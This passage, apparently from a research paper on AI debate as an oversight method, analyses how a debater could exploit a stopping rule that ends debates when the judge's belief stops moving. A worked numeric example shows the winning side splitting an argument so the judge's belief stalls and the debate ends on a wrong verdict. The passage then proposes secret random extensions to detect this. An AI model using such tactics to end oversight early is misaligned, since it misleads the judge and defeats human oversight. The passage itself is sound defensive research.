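These results come from agents that weren't trying to exploit the stopping rule. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues and by Morandi, the models cooperate. Morandi points out that an agent could end a discussion early by making a wrong answer look like a consensus, but doesn't test this. Harrasse and colleagues' advocates argue to win, but their instructions don't mention the stopping rule, and none were trained to exploit it. *Meta-Moderator* compares accuracy on ordinary benchmark questions.

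Such a rule can be easy to exploit. Suppose a debate stops once the judge's belief has changed by less than 5 percentage points in each of two consecutive rounds. The "yes" side has two independent arguments, with strengths of 2.0 and 1.0. The "no" side has twenty, each with a strength of 0.5, so the correct probability of "yes" is 0.1 percent. If the "yes" side simply makes its two arguments, the judge's belief keeps moving by more than 5 points a round until the "no" side is far ahead, and the debate stops after round 12 with the judge's belief in "yes" at 5 percent.

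But the "yes" side can split its second argument into two halves of 0.5 each. After round one, the judge is at 82 percent. In rounds two and three, each half cancels an argument from the other side, so the judge's belief doesn't move and the debate stops. "Yes" wins just before it runs out of arguments. Lin and colleagues ran debates that could end when the speakers became repetitive, so a debater who was ahead might have been able to end the debate early by repeating itself.

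A designer could check whether debates stop too soon by letting a random sample continue well past the stopping point, without telling the debaters which ones, and counting how many verdicts change. Extending one debate in twenty to ten times its normal length would increase the combined length of all the debates by 45 percent. The extension has to be long enough. One extra round would settle the question about the six fair switches, but the fifteen-step proof would need ten extra rounds, and the debate with two hundred weak arguments would need 65 before the verdict changed.
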